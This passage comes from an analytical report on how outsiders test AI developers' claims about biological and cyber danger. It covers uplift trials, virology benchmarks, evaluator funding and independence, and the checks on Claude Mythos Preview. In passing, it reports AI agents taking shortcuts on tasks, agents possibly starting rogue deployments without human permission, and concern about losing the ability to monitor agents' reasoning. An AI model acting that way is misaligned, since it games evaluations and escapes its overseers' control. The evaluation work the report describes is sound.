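Trials this small are still in use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one that compared two models, with ten people per group, a strong outlier, and no internet-only group.

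### Plans as a stand-in for attacks

Both studies graded what people wrote about an attack as a proxy for what they could do. This proxy assumes that a lack of information holds attackers back, and that better written plans lead to more successful attacks.

Both reports give reasons to doubt the first assumption. OpenAI found that step-by-step methods were already easy to find online, and concluded that laboratory access and expertise were more likely to be the obstacle. Mouton and colleagues cite a terrorism database that records only 36 biological attacks in 50 years, with a median death toll of zero, and say that carrying out a plan would probably be harder than writing it. If so, even a large improvement in people's plans might have changed the real danger very little, and finding no improvement gives little evidence about whether a model could help people carry them out.

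Both studies were paper exercises, so neither tested whether a model could help when something goes wrong in the laboratory. A beginner whose experiment has failed might ask a model what to change, and the answer might help more than any amount of planning. Paper exercises can also overstate a model's help, because someone may copy a correct procedure from it without having the skill to follow it.

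OpenAI's marking scheme made the proxy even less sensitive. Participants who missed an early step got no credit for later steps in that part of the task. This is partly reasonable, because an attacker who fails at an early step can't continue. But, as Walsh points out, a person who got only one early step wrong could score about the same as a person who got nothing right. If GPT-4 helped with later steps, some of that help would not have shown in the scores.

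A later RAND paper disputes another common belief, that attackers need tacit knowledge, the skills that people learn by practice and can't easily put into words. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that models can put much of this knowledge into words, and that safety assessments that count on it as a barrier may create a false sense of security. Their evidence is conversations in which three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on recovering a virus. This again tests information, and it doesn't compare the models with an internet search or show that a novice could follow the instructions. Written tests therefore can't settle the dispute, and researchers later turned to laboratory trials with novices, which METR (2026) discusses.

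### What the agreement established

Together, the studies are fairly good evidence that the models of 2023 didn't transform what people with some relevant training could write about a biological attack. Even with such small samples, an average gain of three points on either scale would almost certainly have been detectable. The two studies support this conclusion more strongly than either could alone because they used different tasks and time limits.

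The studies didn't establish that there was no gain, and RAND's report is inconsistent about this. Its key findings say that planning a biological attack was beyond the models' abilities as assistants, while its conclusion says that the results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". The data support only the second statement. Walsh thought RAND's press release also overstated the results, by presenting a finding about plans as one about the risk of an attack.

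The largest gap is that neither study measured how much an unrestricted model helps an unskilled person. RAND's beginners used models with safeguards and had no comparison group. OpenAI's students also used a model with safeguards, and OpenAI found that they were more educated and experienced than it had intended, with a median age of 25. Only PhD biologists had a model that didn't refuse. The missing case is close to what Amodei had described, and an unrestricted model is also what a criminal would have after removing a model's safeguards. Because both studies left this case out, their agreement provides no evidence about it.

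Both studies are out of date, because developers have since replaced GPT-4 and its contemporaries several times. GPT-4 also had no browsing tool in OpenAI's test. By the end of 2023, Casagrande's team had asked more than a dozen questions 10,000 times and found that versions simulating models from several months or a year earlier answered significantly worse. He thought that a study done a year earlier would probably have found a low risk, and that one done a year later might find models that could help an attacker. RAND also said it was an open question whether its finding would last.

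Later results support him, at least for work on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a 2026 study in which novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Anyone who cites the two 2024 studies against a developer's claim about a current model is relying on tests of products from three years earlier.

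## Measure the harmful act more directly: laboratory trials in biology

By May 2025, sixteen months after the RAND and OpenAI studies, Anthropic was reporting a large gain in its own trial of attack planning. An outside team then ran a laboratory trial and found a smaller and much less certain gain. Both results can be right, because the first trial measured planning and the second measured laboratory work.

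### What developers' own trials found

For the system card of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans. Anthropic treats the result as evidence about non-experts, so the trial came close to the case the 2024 studies had left out, but it tested only written plans.

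| Group | Average score | Multiple of the internet-only score |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had decided that a multiple of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a multiple of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's multiple was below 2.8, but Anthropic thought it was too close to rule out the danger. That caution was reasonable because the groups were so small. Anthropic gives a spread of 13 points around each average. If those are standard deviations among about nine people per group, the true multiple could plausibly be from about 1.8 to 3.6.

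Because the internet-only group scored 25%, even perfect plans would have given a multiple of only 4, below the upper threshold of 5. The trial could therefore reassure Anthropic or leave it in doubt, but it couldn't confirm the danger on Anthropic's own scale. Every participant's plan also contained at least one critical failure.

Few other developers were running such trials. *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, lists one for Anthropic and none for six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The list apparently covers only recent models, since it omits the GPT-4 study OpenAI had run the year before.

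Later in 2025 Anthropic moved on to PhD biologists. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial that gave biologists with no weapons expertise 16 hours to write a full protocol for a difficult but published virology procedure. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the work. People using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures and did significantly better than the six people who had only the internet. People using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Neither average was below 1.8, the level Anthropic had said it would consider notable, and nobody produced a complete protocol.

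The 2025 group, using Opus 4.5, had averaged 5.6 failures, so the newer Opus model appeared to help less. The earlier group had four days to use its 16 hours and the later one had three, which may explain some of the difference. Gaps of about one failure between groups of ten are weak evidence about which model is more dangerous. Anthropic also let Mythos Preview write five protocols by itself, and these averaged 4.0 failures, about as good a result as the model achieved with a biologist.

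Anthropic describes no internet-only comparison group for two other trials, so "uplift" in them means the opinion of participants or graders. In one, Anthropic asked ten biologists with Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic scenario, and graders judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. In the other, in June 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 with five teams, each with a PhD biologist, an operational expert and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift, but every plan had critical gaps.

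All five teams also chose the same general class of agent. If the model led them to that choice, their plans are closer to one result than to five independent ones, and a gap in the model's knowledge could explain why all five failed.

In a harmless exercise on crop disease, two of three teams of general biologists with Mythos 5 outperformed all three teams that included plant specialists. Anthropic considers this its strongest sign that the model can replace rare expertise. The teams did the work in 16 hours. Graders estimated that it would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but no team worked without AI to test that estimate.

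### One set of virology questions behind several claims

Developers also support their biology claims with quizzes, which are far cheaper than trials with people. The most widely cited is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), by SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Its questions are about fixing problems in virology experiments and leave out explicitly hazardous material. In the standard version, a model must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Virologists answering questions in their own specialties averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of them, according to METR.

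The system card for Claude Opus 4 says that major developers share the test through the Frontier Model Forum. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) found versions of it in OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic was still using the test for Mythos 5, which scored 56%. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November 2026, uses only the 107 of the test's 279 questions that don't need images.

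The results depend on which version of the test is used. OpenAI and Google used an early set of questions and asked for a single correct answer, which is much easier. On that version, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, but when SecureBio ran the standard version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Google's report gave no human score, and the published human score comes from the harder version, so it can't be fairly compared with Google's result. The change of version may also explain why the human score OpenAI used for comparison fell from 40% to 22.1% between 2025 and 2026.

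Anthropic called the VCT saturated in May 2025, while Epoch AI names it as an exception among biology quizzes that have become too easy. The two were applying different standards. Anthropic wanted to show that a model was worse than experts, but its models had already passed that point. Epoch AI was checking whether scores were near the maximum, and they weren't. The VCT can therefore still rank models, but it can no longer provide reassurance that they are worse than experts.

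Three companies have said that their models know more virology than virologists. All three relied on these questions, so any fault in the questions affects all three claims. One likely fault is that experts wrote the questions in technical language. A model may answer such a question well and still be of little use to a beginner who wouldn't know to ask it.

Outside tests can have the same fault. SecureBio tested an OpenAI model before its release using four sets of knowledge questions and other methods, according to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. A commissioner would need to know whether the VCT was one of the four before counting the result as separate from OpenAI's.

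*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices were 4.16 times as accurate with models as with the internet alone. Unlike the VCT, it compared people with and without a model. But four of its researchers had also worked on the VCT, and some of its questions came from the same source, SecureBio, whose Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers similar skills.

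### Novices in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of novices' hands-on laboratory work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Participants worked alone in a laboratory near Boston for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

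The trial had five tasks, all using harmless materials. Three formed a core sequence that stands in for making a virus: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. Hong and colleagues registered their main analysis in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

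Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Neither this difference nor the difference on any single task was significant. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference on this task was significant.

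People with access to language models also tended to get further before failing. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models was ahead at 21 of them. They also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks, which estimated that access to language models makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Because they chose this analysis after seeing the results, it is better treated as an estimate to check in the next trial than as a finding.

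The trial was large for its field, but still too small given how few participants finished the core sequence. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the group with models to finish it. They calculate that the low completion rate left the trial with only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that models double a novice's odds of success and a 50% chance that they have no effect. A trial like this would miss a doubling 64% of the time, and would find no effect at least 95% of the time if there were none. By itself, a null result therefore lowers the probability of a doubling only from 50% to about 40%.

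The trial's errors should be fairly independent of those in the developers' tests, because instruments measured most outcomes and no grader had to judge a written plan. But the trial had other ties to the developers. The Frontier Model Forum was one of its three funders and had a representative on the advisory board, and staff from six AI companies helped with design and operations. Hong and colleagues also chose the models partly by their VCT scores, although that affected only which products participants could use.

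Other laboratory studies are much smaller. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people carried out basic procedures, with no sign of uplift. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson and colleagues asked employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, to carry out a harmless procedure with bacteria. None had worked in a wet laboratory before. UK AISI also reported hands-on work in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). Hong and colleagues group all three with studies that had ten or fewer participants, lasted a short time, or both. Studies that size can show where beginners get stuck, but would detect only a very large gain.

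### How the results fit together

| Test | Who did the work | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, Mythos 5 | The model alone | Answers to experts' questions | 2.5 times the experts' average |
| Zhang and colleagues | Novices | Answers to biology questions | 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet only |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Non-experts, two days | A written plan | 2.53 times the internet-only score |
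| Anthropic, 2026 | PhD biologists, 16 hours | A written protocol | Significantly better, but none complete |
| Hong and colleagues | Novices, eight weeks | Success in the laboratory | About 1.4 times per task, possibly none |

The age of the models can't explain why the laboratory gain was smaller than the gains on written tasks in 2025. Participants in Hong's trial could use Claude Opus 4, the model behind Anthropic's 2.53-fold gain, and Zhang's novices used models of the same generation. The type of work, the users and chance explain more of the difference.

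The two multiples also measure different things. Anthropic's compares points on a marking scheme, where a plan can earn more points and still fail, while Hong's compares the proportions of people who succeeded. Still, Anthropic's 2.53 lies just inside Hong's interval, so the two trials don't contradict each other numerically.

Much of the knowledge that models show on tests seems not to reach people working in the lab. In Hong's trial, 40% of people with models never uploaded a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

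### Whether knowledge is what stops an attacker

Most of these tests assume that a novice fails for lack of knowledge, which a model could supply. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue instead that skill is often the main barrier, and that a model provides real uplift only when it makes an untrained person competent at the work itself. On their view, a higher score for a written plan is weak evidence of danger. Mouton and colleagues had raised a similar doubt about their own exercise in 2024.

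Brent and McKelvey take the opposite side, arguing in a 2025 RAND paper that models can put much tacit knowledge into words. Anthropic leans slightly the same way. Everyone in its pilot did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, and Anthropic took this as a hint that hands-on skill may be a weaker barrier than many believe. But the procedures were basic, so the result may not apply to harder ones. In the Opus 4 system card, Anthropic said it was unsure how much hands-on skill matters compared with theory.

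Hong's trial has evidence for both sides. Growing cells was thought to depend on skills learned from a mentor, such as keeping samples sterile and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. More than half of the internet-only group grew cells anyway, which supports Brent and McKelvey. Yet about 94% of participants in the two groups failed to complete the core sequence, despite having eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory with internet access.

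The results also make it harder to separate knowledge from skill. Models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, the supposedly manual task. They helped less with assembling DNA, which is partly design work on a computer, because they often suggested the wrong sequences and supplies. Newer models may have improved at this. Anthropic attributes the gains of its Claude 4 models on long virology tasks mainly to better sequence design.

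A second disputed assumption is that novices are the main concern. A trained biologist already has the skills that Hong's participants lacked, so less help could be enough. The experts who tried ChatGPT agent for OpenAI also expected it to help trained people most. Anthropic's 2025 switch to testing PhD biologists fits that view, but the tests were only on paper.

### What no outside trial had tested by late 2026

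No outside team appears to have published a laboratory trial of uplift from any model released in 2026. The newest model in Hong's trial was Claude Opus 4.1, from August 2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both replaced their flagship models several times since. Outside laboratory trials therefore neither confirm nor contradict a developer's claim that a 2026 model can help a novice in the laboratory.

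There also seems to be no laboratory trial with people who have some training, the group that OpenAI's experts worried about most. Hong's participants did each task separately, in a laboratory that someone else had equipped, so the trial didn't test whether a person could obtain materials, set up a laboratory and complete the work from start to finish. The trial used models with their safety filters switched off, but these may not have been helpful-only models. Each participant had only four hours of instruction in using language models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

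Repeating the trial with newer models would help only if it could detect a realistic gain. If 6.6% of people succeed without a model, detecting a doubling 80% of the time with a two-sided test would take about 320 people per group, four times as many as Hong had. Choosing tasks that roughly half the control group can finish, or preregistering progress through the steps as the main measure, would be cheaper. Measuring progress would also test whether the lead that Hong found at 21 of the 22 steps was real.

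## Decide who tests, who pays and who may publish

A laboratory trial with 320 novices in each group needs a funder, staff who know how to run it, and a contract that lets them publish a disappointing result. Whoever controls the money, staff and contract influences which danger claims outsiders test and which results the public sees. If the same people control these for several checks, the checks can share an error even when everyone is honest.

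### Who pays for the tests

Donations pay for most of METR's work. METR's *Updates* reports that METR raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, and it can't accept donations that employees of leading AI companies make or direct. A developer therefore can't cut METR's budget, but it can take away the free access to its models that METR needs for testing.

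METR's donors include foundations, staff of the trading firm Jane Street and UK AISI. The European AI Office, which enforces the European Union's rules on general-purpose models, also pays METR a smaller amount for advice on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. If METR misunderstands how that would happen, the mistake could affect both its own assessments and what the regulator asks of developers.

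UK AISI's donation to METR matters less to the evidence. UK AISI has its own cyber tasks, and the donation doesn't introduce METR's errors into them. The institute's estimate based on METR's data would share those errors even without the donation.

METR and RAND have also had a funder in common. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for Canary, a collaboration between the two to develop tests for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of that was for METR. Any tests Canary produced may share methods as well as a funder. RAND's biology exercise came out nine months before the announcement, so its result can't have depended on Canary's tests.

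Some funders supply a large part of an organisation's budget. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists at least $34.6 million since March 2025 from Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, including $22.7 million in October 2026. A funder of that size can affect the evidence without asking for a particular answer. If it pays for work on one danger and not on another, the second will have no outside results.

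Commercial testers, such as the American defence and technology contractor Booz Allen, get their questions from clients. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports a complaint from Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, that many evaluations measure only performance. He says they often leave out how frequently models write insecure software and how much their answers vary with the prompt. His firm sells evaluations, so he has a reason to find fault with existing ones, but a client that wants to advertise a model has little reason to pay for either measurement.

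Working for a client can cause errors even when the tester has no wish to please, as time pressure did at Irregular, according to its chief executive. When the tester does want to please, it isn't always obvious which result the client would prefer. A developer that wants to release a model soon would probably welcome a reassuring result, but one that sells security tools might welcome an outside report that its model is very good at hacking. Readers should therefore be more sceptical of a result that the client would have preferred.

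### Staff who know each other

Critics of METR and some other evaluators object to their staff's ties with the companies being tested and with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money and people into preventing AI catastrophes. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the leading companies.

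One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. Christiano also founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project. An Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. METR replied that it takes no money from leading developers and that Christiano joined the foundation's board after the investigation had ended.

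METR's reply answers the suspicion that the investigator was protecting a spouse's new employer, although it doesn't show whether the appointment was under discussion at the time. A relative's job can't alter the transcripts and message records that the investigation's main findings depend on, but it could affect how severely an investigator words a conclusion. The investigators had already admitted that a separate worry about discouraging future invitations influenced their drafting.

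The same few people keep doing the checking, which is a more serious overlap. METR and Redwood staff investigated the Hugging Face break-in together, and in October METR reported that one employee from each had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring. Ryan Greenblatt, who took part in the first investigation as Redwood's chief scientist, is now on METR's staff list. METR has also published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. These help readers follow the company over time, but they are much weaker evidence than five reviews by separate organisations would be.

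People with the same background may also take the same threat model for granted. METR says it studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. Evaluators who have thought about this for years will notice signs of it quickly, but may pay less attention to ordinary criminals or routine engineering faults. Shared beliefs probably affect judgements, such as whether a model has a "motive", more than they affect counts of completed tasks.

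Several of METR's results count against the idea that effective altruist beliefs bias it strongly towards alarm, though they don't rule out some bias. METR cut its estimate for GPT-5.4 from 13 hours to 6 after finding shortcuts, and it normally counts cheating as failure, which lowers its figures. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make them highly robust.

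### Who may publish, and what

That report is also the clearest public account of how contract terms affect evidence. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, raw reasoning text and confidential information. Under earlier arrangements, METR had to submit certain evaluation reports to companies for approval. For this report, the companies couldn't approve or block publication, and METR sent them a draft a week before release for information only.

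Each company could also leave the exercise silently until it approved the release of its confidential information. It could redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions. METR says that some interesting supporting details were redacted without any note.

METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies, to protect its relationships with them. It stands by its conclusions, and leaving out weak claims is often good practice. But evaluators who want to be invited back will tend to make similar omissions, so several reports could be too mild for the same reason.

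The terms of other arrangements vary a lot:

| Arrangement | Scope | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's report on four developers | Risks from agents used inside the companies | No company approval of the report, but each company approved the release of its own confidential information |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Anthropic's approval needed |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four claims about whether models covertly work against the company | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
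| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internals during training | Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and will publish some of what it learns |

Apollo's agreement, which Mowshowitz quotes, handles redactions better than METR's did. OpenAI can remove even the evidence behind a conclusion, but Apollo may explain how the removal affects the conclusion and readers' ability to assess it. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

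METR's scope at OpenAI is narrower than METR had proposed. It will study misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, and will set its own priorities within that run. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve individual members of the research teams, and that it gives different assessors different terms. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but its objection is sound, because a company that can choose the researchers can exclude a critic without changing the report.

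Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Such a review could find gaps in those tests, but it is less independent than a new set of tests would be because it starts from OpenAI's choices.

Goodfire's position is closer to a supplier's. Mowshowitz thinks the work looks much like a contract job for OpenAI, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. Even so, a tester whose client might buy it has an unusual incentive to please that client.

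### Results that never appear

A developer that can withhold results can mislead readers even if it accurately reports every result it publishes. Suppose a developer commissions three tests, each as accurate as those in the earlier calculation and with independent errors, and publishes just one null result. Readers who think there was only one test will put the probability that the model is dangerous at about 9%. But if the model has the capability, each test has a 20% chance of missing it, so the chance that at least one of the three misses it is 49%. If the developer would have published any null result and hidden the rest, the true probability that the model is dangerous is about 17%.

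A commissioner can reduce this problem by registering every test before it starts, as Hong and colleagues did with the main analysis of their laboratory trial. The register only has to list the model, the tester and the question. Readers could then see which tests had begun but never been reported. METR's report on the four developers had no such register, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew.

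Confidentiality also limits what evaluators can say elsewhere. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a policy that restricts staff to public information when they comment on companies. Staff refer to unreleased models by animal codenames, and only the researchers on an evaluation can read what the model wrote. METR also considers it a leak to confirm that it has no access to a model, because that helps people guess which models it can access.

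Evaluators probably have to accept these rules to get any access. But under them, fewer colleagues can check an evaluator's interpretation of a transcript, and METR's silence about a model isn't evidence of anything.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Good publication terms are of limited use if employees are afraid to talk to the evaluators. OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang around the start of October 2026. All three worked on safety, and two had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

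Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigators. In a post reproduced in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job, and he believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied.

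OpenAI rejects their account. In a statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and referred to a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described. It said it hadn't fired them for raising safety concerns and had never fired anyone for doing so. It hasn't said publicly what the three did.

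The accounts may overlap more than they seem. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which unnamed people said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. If that report is right, both sides agree that contact with outsiders was at issue for at least some of the three, but disagree about whether it broke the rules, which can't be determined from the public record.

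The harm to later evidence depends mostly on what the remaining employees believe. If they can't tell which conversations are allowed, they will avoid some that are. The dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. The November agreement does part of this for Apollo's assessors, because OpenAI approves in advance a list of employees they can speak to. If anyone else approaches them, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's report on the agreements. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

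This is clearer than no rule, but an employee who disagrees with management about a danger may have to tell management before talking to Apollo. A channel that OpenAI doesn't monitor, such as an evaluator's own confidential contact address, would bring in different evidence. OpenAI could still object to the release of trade secrets at the publication stage.

Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed its new agreement with METR about six weeks later, so it hasn't pulled back.

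### Whether companies respond

An outside result is more valuable if the developer has to answer it, because the answer may expose a mistake in the test or lead to a repair that others can check. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, examines how often developers answer such results publicly.

Researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of the 1,120 distinct findings in these reports, 211 were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might be a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. The study's criteria for significant risk were met by 179 of the 211. For 154 of those 179, or 86%, the researchers found no specific and proportionate company response, such as a model change, a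 new safeguard or an access restriction. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

Companies may have acted on some of the findings in the 86%, since a response counted only if the company documented it publicly and attributed it to the finding. A developer that quietly retrained its model would be counted the same as one that did nothing. Some findings may also have been wrong, although a company that thought so could have explained why, as OpenAI did when it published its reasons for declining some of the recommendations it received on gpt-oss.

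The study could include only published findings, so it misses any that companies withheld. It also ends in August 2026, before the agreements that put outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Those agreements could raise the response rate, since an evaluator working on site can ask what happened to a finding.

The Belfer researchers compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. A commissioner can write a simple version of these procedures into a contract by requiring the developer to answer each significant finding publicly by a set date. The evaluator should then get access to the repaired model to check whether the repair worked.

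### What the rules require

Several rules now call for outside assessment, but a check can satisfy them and still share most of its errors with the developer's own tests. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for signatories to have their riskiest models tested by independent outside evaluators as well as by their own staff. A company can skip the outside evaluators if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searches and can't find anyone qualified. The Code's qualifications cover expertise, information security and respect for confidential information, but don't require evaluators to use different tasks or methods from the developer's.

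The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). ITPro reported that OpenAI cites its November agreements as support for its commitments under the accord. On OpenAI's reading, then, an assessor can count as independent even though the company limits its scope and approves which staff it may interview. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disclosing conflicts of interest and for cooling-off periods, but these concern ties between people and companies.

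Illinois's SB 315 and California's law on AI auditors also call for outside assessment. Anyone relying on an assessment under either law should check whether "independence" in that law refers to payment, employment or method.

Lawsuits are another way to get evidence. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control. A court can order a company to hand over records it would not offer an evaluator. But lawsuits are slow, and prosecutors look for violations of the law rather than dangerous capabilities.

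### When overlap is worth accepting

AI companies and safety officials defend the current evaluators by saying that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from leading developers are well suited to judge what models can do. Earlier cases support them. A METR employee found a flaw in Anthropic's monitoring, and Glazunov and Brand got far higher hacking scores with better tools. A tester with no ties and little experience would probably have done neither.

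The earlier calculation gives a rough idea of how much is lost by choosing a less competent tester. Suppose a developer's positive test has put the probability that its model has a dangerous capability at 0.77, and a commissioner can choose between two outside testers. One is as accurate as the developer, but half of its errors have the same causes as the developer's. The other's errors have entirely separate causes, but it detects the capability in only 20% of models that have it. Both wrongly report the capability in 10% of models that lack it.

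| Outsider | Probability if it finds the capability | Probability if it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled, with half its errors shared | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Unskilled, with separate errors | 0.87 | 0.75 |

When an outside tester confirms a danger claim, the result is about equally informative whether the tester is skilled but shares some of the developer's errors, or unskilled but independent. If neither finds anything, the skilled tester's result is much stronger evidence, despite the shared errors, because an unskilled tester will find nothing most of the time whether or not the model is dangerous. Excluding everyone with a connection to the developers would therefore be a mistake if it meant hiring people who can't get the best out of a model.

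This argument justifies using skilled people, but not giving all the work to the same ones. A second team can include former laboratory staff and still write its own tasks and choose its own tools. Evaluators could also recruit from security firms, virology laboratories and statistics departments, and train people who have no history in AI safety. In August, METR had enough money to do some of this.

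Rival developers also have the skills to test models. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models, which Curi reports some consider unlikely because of the competition between them. A rival has little reason to be lenient, so its favorable review would be more credible than a friend's. But rivals use many of the same benchmarks and may share an interest in convincing governments that the industry can police itself.

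An overlap threatens the evidence if it can change the tasks, the scoring, the choice of records or the decision to publish. A joint project to build tests can change the tasks, and a developer's power to pick interviewees can change what evaluators hear. A shared donor, a former employer or a marriage mostly damages trust, unless the person involved also has a say over the tasks, scoring, records or publication. Disclosing such a tie is enough if someone without it can check the work. If the tie affects the tests themselves, disclosure only warns readers, and the commissioner needs another team.

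## Read results that seem to disagree: the checks on Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners because of its hacking ability, and outsiders started checking the company's claims within days. By June, a government institute had called the model a step up, and a security firm had argued that small, cheap models could do much of the same work. The lead maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had seen Mythos find one minor flaw. All three could be right, because Anthropic had made several claims and they had tested different ones.

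### What Anthropic claimed

An attacker must find a flaw in software (vulnerability discovery) and turn it into a working attack (exploit development). In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, written for Anthropic, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported great progress in both.

They reported finding thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine, told each copy of the model to look for flaws in a different file, and had another copy check the reports.

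The exploit development test used flaws in Firefox that the next version of the browser had already fixed. Claude Opus 4.6 had built a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

Another of Anthropic's tests measured a mix of finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash from each run on a five-level scale. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest levels, more than twice as many as Opus 4.6 if the older model's counts for those levels don't overlap. It also took full control of ten programs, the highest level, while Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and never went higher. Even Anthropic's figures therefore show a much larger gain in exploiting flaws than in finding them. A month earlier, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far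 better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, so there was less room for improvement in finding them.

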